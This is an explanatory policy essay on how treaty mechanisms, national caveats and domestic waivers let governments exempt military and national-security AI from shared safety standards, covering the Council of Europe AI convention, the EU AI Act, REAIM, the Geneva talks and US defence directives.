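# Local exemptions and national caveats as a threat to shared AI safety standards

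## What counts as an override of a shared AI safety standard?

A shared AI safety standard is a set of requirements for AI systems that several states or organisations have said they will meet. The requirements may cover how developers test a system, what records they keep, who can switch it off, or which uses are off limits. Many such standards do not apply to every adopter in every case. An adopter may exclude a whole field, join on special terms, suspend a rule during an emergency, or let a senior official skip it, and governments do so most often for military work. "Override" is a general word for any means by which an adopter stops a requirement from applying to it in some case.

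Governments usually have ordinary reasons for wanting an override. Pellet (2000), in *Fifth report on reservations to treaties*, described treaties as "voluntary traps", which states enter freely and can escape only under strict conditions. He wrote for the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. In his account, governments try to keep some freedom of action where the subject is especially sensitive, the obligations are very heavy, or the parties differ too much for one uniform rule. Military AI plausibly fits all three. Tolerating some overrides brings more states in but makes the standard less uniform, and that loss of uniformity can go too far. Every standard has a core of requirements without which it no longer serves its purpose (treaty lawyers speak of the "object and purpose"). If overrides weaken that core, little of the shared standard remains,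 even though the parties still share a document.

### The forms a standard takes

- A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is one.
- A statute binds those within a legislature's reach, as the EU's AI Act of 2024 does across the member states.
- A technical norm is a specification that engineers and auditors work to, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation.
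- A political pledge is a public promise without legal force, such as the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States drew up.
- A supplier's usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may not do with its models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publishes one.

A standard's legal form determines how much effort an override takes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. A government that wants out of a non-binding provision needs no formal procedure and can simply stop complying. An elaborate override clause is therefore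 a good sign, because its drafters expected the obligation to constrain governments.

### A worked example

Suppose a group of states adopts two rules for AI systems that help select targets. The testing rule requires a body independent of both the developer and the armed forces to test a system before any of the states uses it. Under the stop rule, a human must be able to stop the system while it runs.

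The testing rule in the example is invented, but parts of it are close to what governments have already promised. States that endorse the Political Declaration accept that military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing" across its life cycle and that they should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. As of 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute (2023). The declaration does not require independent testing. It leaves open who does the testing and calls only for a state's own defence personnel to be able to audit the system. Civilian rules do not go much further. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample with a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The rule in the example therefore goes further than what most governments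 have so far accepted.

Target selection is also a practical concern. Oliverio (2026) reported from a Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 that critics warn AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate.

### What each mechanism does to the rule

A **scope exclusion** is a clause in the standard itself that puts a whole field outside it for every party. Adding the sentence "this standard does not apply to national defence" would remove both halves of the example without any party having to announce anything. Pellet illustrates the point with two older agreements on settling disputes between states. The European convention of 1957 excluded disputes about purely domestic matters for all its parties. Under the revised General Act of Arbitration of 1949, a state could exclude the same disputes, but only by saying so when it joined, and the treaty still applied in full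 among the others. An exclusion also needs clearly defined terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons", which would make a clause that exempts such weapons, or exempts everything else, unclear too.

A **security exception** is also part of the text, but it has no effect until a state relies on it. It lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests, as under Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the example, a government would cite those interests to justify fielding an untested targeting system. Lawyers call the exception self-judging if that government alone decides whether the conditions are met.

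The International Law Commission's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) defines a **reservation** as a unilateral statement, made on joining a treaty, by which a state purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A state might accept the stop rule and decline the testing rule. More likely, it would announce that its defence ministry's own test centre will do the testing and that it considers this just as good. Under the guide, this is also a reservation, because a state that promises to meet an obligation by different means still changes the obligation, even if it judges those means equivalent.

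States also attach **interpretive declarations**, which state how a party reads a provision and are not supposed to change it. For example, a state might declare, "We understand 'independent' to mean that the testers do not report to the developer." A declaration that "we understand 'independent' to include the developer's own staff" would defeat the rule. Under the guide, whether a statement is an interpretive declaration or a reservation depends on the legal effect the state intends, whatever the state calls it. A reader determines that intent by interpreting the statement in good faith, using the ordinary meaning of its words and the treaty it refers to. If a state makes its membership conditional on its own reading, the rules on reservations apply. A separate body of law governs whether a given reservation is valid.

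A **derogation** is a temporary suspension of some obligations in a declared emergency, under conditions set by the treaty. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is the familiar model. After an attack, a state in the example might suspend the testing rule for six months but keep the stop rule, because the treaty's drafters had barred its suspension. A derogation differs from a reservation in its timing. As Pellet notes, a state uses a reservation to tell the other parties at the outset how its commitment is limited, and an escape clause to deal with difficulties that nobody foresaw. Allies who had planned around tested systems would therefore learn of the change during the crisis.

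A **waiver** is permission from a named official to skip a requirement in a particular case. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole. The review also has a scope exclusion. It does not cover non-lethal systems or systems that protect bases and ships from attack, which, as War on the Rocks explains, go through existing review processes instead. These systems don't need a waiver because the extra review never applies to them.

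Defence departments use "waiver" to mean an exemption signed by the minister. Treaty lawyers use the word differently. In Pellet's usage, the permission comes from the other parties or from a body that monitors the treaty. Under the 1947 GATT, a waiver needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and that majority had to include more than half of the members. For the testing rule, a defence waiver would let a minister excuse the minister's own army, while a treaty waiver would require the government to ask its partners first.

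**Tailoring** means adjusting a standard's requirements to a particular use by dropping, adding or replacing some of them. For example, an underwater drone may be out of radio contact for hours, so no operator can send it a stop command. Its engineers might replace the live stop with a timer and a boundary that the drone cannot cross. Pellet quotes a similar idea from Georges Droz, formerly of the Hague Conference on Private International Law, who said that reservations amputate a treaty's provisions, while "options" adapt the treaty to specific needs within limits set by its text. Without such limits, a series of individually sensible substitutions could remove the stop rule altogether, and the only record might be in an engineering file.

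A **national caveat** is a limit that a government places on what its own forces may do under a multinational command. Suppose a coalition's plan lets crews act on an AI system's target recommendations, but one government orders its crews to wait until their own national officer confirms each target. Those crews then cannot carry out the plan as written. Real caveats are similar. *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (Tidey, 2025) describes a recurrent one that requires a contingent's senior officer to get authorisation from home before joining any new operation.

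**Withdrawal** frees a state from both halves of the rule for all its systems. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that invokes a ground for withdrawing has to notify the other parties and give its reasons. The Political Declaration has no exit procedure, so an endorsing state could drop its promises without telling anyone.

### Loosening and tightening

Most of these mechanisms reduce the obligations of the state that uses them, but some add to them. Pellet gives the example of opting-in clauses, by which a state accepts obligations that the treaty would not otherwise impose. In the target-selection case, a government could promise to retest each system every year, or to have two people confirm every target.

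The word "caveat" is ambiguous because people use it both for exceptions that loosen a shared standard and for restrictions that tighten it. A diplomat who accepts an AI pledge "with a caveat for national security" is loosening it, while a NATO caveat usually restricts what forces may do. In Tidey's example of aircraft responding to airspace violations, one country may let its pilots shoot an object down on radar readings alone, while another requires them to see it first. The second country has the stricter rule, and its caveat tightens the shared standard if that standard is about avoiding mistaken attacks.

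The same caveat is a loss to the commander, because NATO defines caveats by reference to the operation plan rather than a safety rule. It counts as a caveat any national limitation that keeps its commanders from using forces fully in line with the approved plan. That explains how NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, could complain in October 2025 that caveats "are holding us back", even though some of them make a wrongful shoot-down less likely. It also means that a limit on forces can occasionally loosen a safety standard. For example, a government that forbids its contingent to share technical data with the coalition's testers restricts its own troops and also weakens the testing rule. Whether an override loosens or tightens a standard therefore has to be judged against the shared safety requirement, whatever its effect on the mission.

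### Five questions to ask of any override

Two overrides can both put an untested system into use but damage the standard to very different degrees. Five questions help to tell them apart: who decides, who is told, what minimum requirements still apply, when the override ends, and how the other parties to the standard can respond.

The decision to override a standard can belong to a single official, a government relying on a self-judging exception, or a supermajority of the other parties. The check is weaker when the decision-maker is closer to the people who want to use the system.

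Disclosure varies just as widely. A state must put a reservation in writing and communicate it to the other parties and to states entitled to join, and under the Commission's guide it should give reasons where possible, whereas a ministry may never disclose a waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review of autonomous weapons. According to the outlet, either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for any that did. The statement therefore didn't show how well the rule was working.

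A floor is a minimum that still applies when an adopter uses an override. A waiver of independent testing might leave in-house testing and the stop rule in place, or it might leave no requirements. If the ability to stop the system is part of the standard's core, a floor that omits it is too low, even if it preserves many other requirements.

Some overrides expire, but a scope exclusion normally lasts until the parties amend the text. Treaty drafters have found ways to discourage long-lasting overrides. Under the 1967 European convention on the adoption of children, a reservation lasted five years, and the state had to make a new declaration to renew it. A 1938 international labour convention on wage statistics let states exclude parts of it but required them to report each year on any progress towards applying those parts. A similar clause for the testing rule would make a government explain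 each year why it still had no independent testers.

The mechanism also affects how other states can respond. They can object to a reservation by formally stating that they do not accept it. Under certain conditions, reservations are also reciprocal, so if one state uses a reservation to exempt itself from a provision, its partners may be released from that provision in their dealings with it. Suspensions under an escape clause generally are not reciprocal. Reciprocity suits tariffs, where a partner can withdraw a benefit in return, but it fits safety rules badly. If one state fielded an untested targeting system, its partner's remedy would be permission to field an untested one too.

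## What do today's international AI commitments exempt?

Governments have not yet written binding international rules for military AI. The two main binding texts on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention and the EU's AI Act, exclude defence, and the texts that do cover armed forces are voluntary pledges.

### The Council of Europe convention, clause by clause

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, places general duties on its parties. They must keep the whole life cycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, adopt measures for transparency and accountability, and have an independent body with the powers and money to oversee compliance. The treaty contains no test protocol, so this body is its nearest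 equivalent to the independent tester in the targeting example.

Article 3 sets the convention's scope. Article 3(1)(a) requires every party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, so a ministry can't avoid it by hiring a contractor. Most of the rest of the article relieves parties of some obligation.

Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests. The clause adds an "understanding" that the party will still respect applicable international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. This repeats what the state already owes under other treaties. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) describes the usual human rights test, under which an interference with rights must have a basis in law, leave the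 essence of the right intact and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. A party that uses Article 3(2) avoids everything the convention would have added, such as the transparency measures and the oversight body.

The explanatory report also describes the exception as narrow, covering an activity "only if and insofar" as it relates to national security. A dual-use system, which has both security and ordinary uses, stays under the treaty for its ordinary uses. So does regular police work, as long as national security is not at stake. The treaty would cover a face-recognition system that helps police find burglars, but probably not the same system used by a counter-espionage service. These limits are helpful, but the report carries a notice that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

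No clause authorizes an outside body to decide whether an activity concerns national security. Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, including discussion in the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing assembly. Article 3(2) lacks the words "it considers", which drafters use to expressly let each state judge for itself whether an exception applies. In practice, though, a government's own classification would stand until another party disputed it.

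Article 3(4) excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This exclusion applies to every party, whereas Article 3(2) is optional, so a government could choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The explanatory report adds that international law still covers defence AI. But a party could not use the treaty to question the conduct of a partner's army, as it could if it doubted whether a partner's security service was respecting human rights, by raising the "understanding" in Article 3(2).

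Neither paragraph defines its key term. Suppose soldiers fly surveillance drones along a border to look for smugglers. A government might call that national defence, national security or ordinary law enforcement, and it has a reason to choose defence because only that label comes with no conditions.

The exemption for research is narrower than the one for defence. Under Article 3(3), the convention does not apply to research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The parties must still exchange information, where appropriate, about risks that emerge from research, and the defence exclusion keeps no comparable duty.

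Private companies that are not working for the state come under Article 3(1)(b). A party must "address risks and impacts" from their activities, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Under the explanatory report, these can include administrative and even voluntary measures. Each party must file a declaration stating its choice, and may change the declaration at any time. This arrangement resembles the treaty "options" that Georges Droz contrasted with reservations, except that its outer limit is very loose. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argued that the lack of clarity about private actors could jeopardise the convention's overall aim, and called Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That description suits Article 3(4) better, since Article 3(2) at least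 has a condition that other parties can point to.

### A ban on reservations that costs defence ministries nothing

Article 34 looks strict by comparison, because it forbids every reservation but one. A federal state may reserve the right to take on obligations in a way that fits the division of power between its central government and its constituent states, but the convention must still apply to the central government. A state could not, for example, use a reservation to exclude its tax authority.

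No government needed a reservation for its army, because Article 3(4) of the treaty already excludes defence for every party. This is worse for a government's treaty partners than a reservation would have been, because they have no statement to object to. If the treaty had covered defence and allowed reservations, some governments might not have filed any.

The reporting rules have the same gap. Under Article 24, parties report what they have done to implement Article 3(1)(a) and (b), which cover public authorities and private actors. The article doesn't require them to report how often they relied on Article 3(2), or for what. The exclusion is also hard to remove because an amendment takes effect only after all parties have accepted it, so a single government can keep defence outside the treaty indefinitely. A party can leave much more easily, by denouncing the treaty at any time without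 giving reasons, and its denunciation usually takes effect between three and four months later.

### Who has joined, and on what terms

The convention is not in force. In October 2026, its page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

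According to the explanatory report, eleven non-European or observer states took part in the negotiations. Of these, five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and six have not (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru). Generous exemptions are meant to attract wide membership. The treaty has a fair number of signatures, but almost no governments have consented to be bound by it. It is still early, and ratification is often slow for reasons unrelated to a treaty's content. Even so, there is little evidence so far that excluding defence was enough to persuade governments to join.

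Three signatories have filed declarations, all of them dealing with private actors.

| | How it will treat private actors | What a partner learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Applies the treaty's principles and obligations through the AI Act, with other EU law in support | The choice, and the statute that carries it out |
| Norway | Applies the same principles and obligations | The choice, but no law by name |
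| Ukraine | Takes "other appropriate measures" | That it chose the looser path, but not what the measures are |

The EU's statement is the most useful of these, because a partner can look up the AI Act and see what companies in the EU must do. But the content of the EU's commitment may change whenever the EU amends the Act. Norway's statement is only one sentence long, but it is unqualified. Ukraine's repeats the wording of the treaty and adds no detail, which leaves the uncertainty that Opinio Juris warned about. The explanatory report expects the approaches of such parties to "develop over time", but sets no date.

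Ukraine filed a further declaration that the convention will not apply in areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine has regained control and restored constitutional order there. This is also an override, but a far better one, because it has a stated reason, a defined area and an end point, and it excuses Ukraine from duties it cannot perform. The other signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had no declaration on the database and can wait until they ratify to make their choice.

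### How the EU AI Act treats military systems

The AI Act comes closer to a safety standard in the engineering sense. It bans some practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems, including documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from all of these rules where, and in so far as, any public body or private firm sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged. Unlike the Council of Europe treaty, the Act treats security and defence alike and sets no condition on either exemption.

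The exclusion depends on purpose, and software changes purpose easily. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes through the possible crossings.

| What happens | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A firm sells a targeting system that armies alone use | No | Nobody |
| An army lends its surveillance software to the police, even temporarily | Yes, for the police use | The police, unless the system already complies |
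| A firm sells one image-analysis tool to both hospitals and a defence ministry | Yes | The firm, while the ministry's military use stays outside |
| An army takes a civilian planning tool and uses it in operations | No, for the army's use | Nobody for that use, though the seller keeps its duties for the civilian product |

Once the Act applies, how much it requires depends on the system's risk class. The rule on returning systems sensibly aims to stop a government from developing a tool under the military exclusion and then using it on the public without following civilian rules. But the burden of compliance falls on the body that puts the system to its new use. A police force that borrows military software would have to show compliance for a system it did not build, and the developer may never have written the documents the police need, because no rule required them.

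A system that moves from civilian to military use no longer has to meet the Act's requirements. An army may alter a program tested for civilian conditions and use it in combat, and the Act attaches no duty to the alteration. Much of the original testing may still be relevant, but the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for checking. For a shared standard, this matters more than the exemption for purpose-built weapons, because armed forces increasingly use the same commercial models as everyone else, and the maker's civilian compliance can give a false impression that they are safe in combat.

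The national security part of the exclusion worried civil society groups more than the military part. European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, argued that governments could invoke security to use surveillance tools that the Act otherwise bans. The Act partly addresses this by excluding only systems used "exclusively" for these purposes. Governments also do not have complete freedom to decide what falls outside EU law on security grounds. The EU's Court of Justice has held that some duties on private firms to keep or hand over data for security services remain subject to it.

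### How the exemptions came about

The AI Act's exclusion grew during the legislative process. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022, the member states agreed on a position that extended the exclusion to defence and national security. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 did not contain that extension, but the final compromise did.

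The hardest argument in the Council of Europe negotiations was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and several other non-European states wanted to let each party decide. The EU, which was about to impose binding duties on its own companies, wanted them covered. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, after the second of three readings, left every provision open to further objections. The negotiators eventually compromised on the declaration system in Article 3(1)(b). Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the way the treaty treats public and private actors to its negotiation inside an organisation with its own mandate and habits.

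According to the explanatory report, the observers included 68 civil society and industry representatives. Many were unhappy with the direction of the talks. In early 2024 a large coalition of organisations published an open letter asking the negotiators not to give companies or national security a blanket exemption. They objected that the treaty would otherwise be weakest where the state has the most power over individuals. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described the exclusions as concessions usually needed to satisfy many nations at once.

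Governments have made three main arguments for leaving the military out, and they are not equally good.

One explanation for these exemptions is that the organisations lack legal competence over defence and national security. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The defence wording in Article 3(4) comes from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope, so a negotiator in Strasbourg could reply that it had no mandate to regulate armies. This explains Article 3(4) fairly well but not Article 3(2), because the Statute's exclusion refers to defence and the explanatory report itself lists human rights treaties that cover national security. The organisation's history also weakens a strict reading of the exclusion. The Council of Europe produced the European Convention on Human Rights,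 whose court has ruled on killings by British soldiers in Iraq.

Another argument for exemption is that outside auditors, public registers and technical files could reveal what a system can do and how to defeat it. Recital 24 of the AI Act refers to the "operational needs" of national security work. The concern is real, but it is a better argument for confidential procedures than for none. The Act already has police register many of their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Inspectors with security clearance could similarly check a defence ministry's systems.

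The remaining argument is that another body of law fits better. Recital 24 calls public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument is strongest for battlefield decisions, because the law of armed conflict has detailed rules on whom and what a force may attack, and civilian product law has none. But the law of armed conflict sets no standard for how reliable software must be. Its closest equivalent to the testing rule is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Each state carries out that review itself and need not publish it, and the United States has never joined the protocol. Armed forces also use AI for recruitment, maintenance and surveillance in peacetime, when most of the law of armed conflict doesn't apply. The argument would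 justify a separate military standard, but it is a much weaker reason for having no standard at all.

### The voluntary military commitments

Governments have tried to fill part of the gap with pledges. The US-led Political Declaration is the most specific. Its endorsers promise to test their systems and to have a way to deactivate one that misbehaves. Thirty-two states had endorsed it in November 2023, and almost sixty had by late 2024. They include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

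The declaration has no military exemption because it is entirely about military AI. Governments softened it during drafting instead. The version that the United States presented in February 2023 included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November left it out. Many people would consider that commitment central to any military AI standard. Because it was dropped before states endorsed the final text, no state has had to explain an exception to it.

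The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Its record of support is discouraging:

- At The Hague in February 2023, about sixty states, including both the United States and China, supported a short "call to action". Israel attended without signing, and the hosts had not invited Russia.
- In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which did include human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The United States was among them. China was not.
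- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a document with about twenty principles. Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom signed. The United States and China did not.

As the texts became more detailed, the large military powers dropped out one after the other. The detail may not be the cause, since relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened by 2026. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said the governments at A Coruña faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared binding themselves while rivals did not. That fear is odd, given that the document had no legal force. Governments that avoid even a pledge they could drop at will presumably expect it to have consequences for them, perhaps in domestic politics or as a first step towards a treaty.

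### Geneva, November 2026

Work on a possible treaty on lethal autonomous weapons has gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. From 2023, the convention's expert group on these weapons had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so it could discuss what rules might contain while leaving open whether the result would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

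The parties then met in Geneva for a week and finished before dawn on 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so the majority could not outvote them.

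The compromise was a mandate to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The states did not commit to making it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (carried by The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

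The Swiss reading has some merit, since the parties have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument and have a deadline. But the consensus rule gives every state more power than a reservation to a finished treaty would, because a veto during drafting keeps a provision out for everyone, including the hundred or so governments that wanted it. Those governments could negotiate a binding treaty elsewhere, but they would have to do so without the largest producers of the weapons.

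The mandate also covers only lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, rather than all military AI. A program that recommends targets to an officer, who then approves each strike, would probably fall outside it, depending on the definition the drafters adopt. If so, the system in the targeting example will remain exempt from the Council of Europe convention and the AI Act, and its users will have made no international promises about it beyond what they endorsed in the Political Declaration or at a REAIM summit.

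## How do governments waive AI safety rules for military use?

The international texts mostly don't cover armed forces, so a government usually writes the safety rules for its own military AI systems and can exempt itself from them. The United States is the best-documented case. Its officials have worked under a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a White House framework for other national security uses of AI, and the usage terms of the companies that supply the models. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the directive, revoked the memorandum behind the framework, and tried to make suppliers drop their own limits.

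### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued the latest published edition of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. American policy permits such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition neither banned them nor required a "human in the loop", and the 2023 edition doesn't either. The directive does require senior review in two stages.

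In the first review, before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They also check that there is a credible test plan and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

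The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By this point, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantially different.

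Any of these senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need, a phrase that the directive does not define. A single waiver can remove both approvals and all the checks that officials would have made before giving them. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and requires no written reasons or notice to Congress or allies. However, section 1066 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 now requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year through 2029 to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers.

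The loophole that Human Rights Watch complained of is real but narrower than the word suggests, because the waiver covers only the senior review. The directive's chapter on testing still applies, as do the duty to conduct a legal review and the rule that operators must be able to deactivate the system. In the targeting example, the stop rule would still apply in full after a waiver. The testing rule would apply in a weaker form, because the armed service that wants the weapon would be the main judge of its own tests. The Pentagon's operational test office, which sits outside the services, also evaluates the programmes it oversees.

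The directive's scope is a bigger problem than its waiver. A "semi-autonomous" weapon does not need the senior review, and the definition of that term includes systems that find potential targets, cue them to an operator and rank them, as long as the operator selects the target. A program that recommends targets for an officer to approve would therefore need no waiver. The directive does not apply to programs that are not part of a weapon, or to cyber weapons. It calls for officials to document why a weapon does not need senior review, but that document stays inside the department.

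The public can't tell how this works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would. Nearly three years later, the outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

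The usual defence of an emergency waiver is speed. In *Winning by the Rules*, an article on legal reviews of weapons, Wood and Hamilton (2026) treat it as a familiar lesson of Ukraine that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can. A two-stage review by officials at this level could well delay a useful defensive system while soldiers who need it die. That is a good reason to have a waiver, but not to leave it without an end date, since an emergency that justifies fielding a weapon in March may be over by September.

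### The waiver in the 2024 framework

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had a much more careful waiver. The framework covered AI in "national security systems", the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar work, and left weapons to Directive 3000.09.

The framework banned some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. They could not let AI estimate likely civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people in charge of the estimate, and they could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, an agency had to, at a minimum, write a risk assessment, test the system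 in a realistic setting, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not worked on the system also had to evaluate it.

Only the minimum practices were open to waiver. The power belonged to each agency's chief AI officer, who had to consult relevant officials such as those for civil liberties and privacy, and could not delegate the decision. The officer had to find in writing, after a risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would do one of these things:

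- increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations
- create exceptionally grave damage to national security.

A waiver lasted at most a year, though the officer could renew it. The officer had to report each waiver to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The report had to include the waiver's scope, the justification and the evidence. Each year the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had to publish the total number of waivers and how many were still active.

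This is close to an ideal waiver. A named person is accountable for it, it expires, it doesn't lift the bans on prohibited uses, and someone outside the agency is told quickly. But the chief AI officer works for the agency that wants the system, "unacceptable impediment" is a broad ground for a waiver, and nothing limited the number of renewals. The public would have learned only the number of waivers, and allies would have learned no more than that.

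Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices. The Department of Defense (2024) reported that it was developing guidance for certifying compliance with all of them. The framework also ordered agencies to follow the Political Declaration on military AI, a diplomatic pledge.

### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, the Biden memorandum on national security AI, "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but this guidance probably includes it, since the framework existed to carry out a section of NSM-25. The instruction for US agencies to follow the Political Declaration was presumably rescinded too, but the memorandum leaves in place the United States' separate endorsement of the declaration.

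The memorandum keeps several of the framework's aims. AI in national security must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", agencies must test it, its use must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders remain accountable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critique by a privacy group, dismisses the language on rights as lip service. That may be too harsh, since much depends on rules that other officials were told to write. But it is much harder for an inspector to check whether an agency's AI is "steerable" enough than whether the agency completed a risk assessment under the old framework.

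The department had until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09, and other officials had the same deadline to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. Standard testing methods were due a month later. The department does not appear to have published a new directive, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force. The governance policy was meant to replace rules that lapsed on the day of signing, which left agencies with no common list of minimum practices for up to 90 days. It is unclear whether that gap has closed, and part of the answer will stay secret because the annex is classified.

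Civilian agencies have firmer rules under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, but its waiver resembles the one in the 2024 framework. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular high-impact system after determining, from a written risk assessment, that compliance would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer reports waivers to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary of them. The public can therefore learn why a benefits office waived a rule. Even under the 2024 framework, it would have learned only how many waivers the intelligence agencies had granted. The June memorandum says the new national security policy should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".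 If the drafters followed that instruction, they may have restored a similar waiver.

The memorandum also creates a waiver for a very different purpose. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, but an agency head may grant an exception. One of those policies is that no company may be able to disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

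| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the waiver lifts | Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Minimum safety practices for one AI application | The duty to drop a supplier |
| Who grants it | Deputy Secretary of Defense | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency head |
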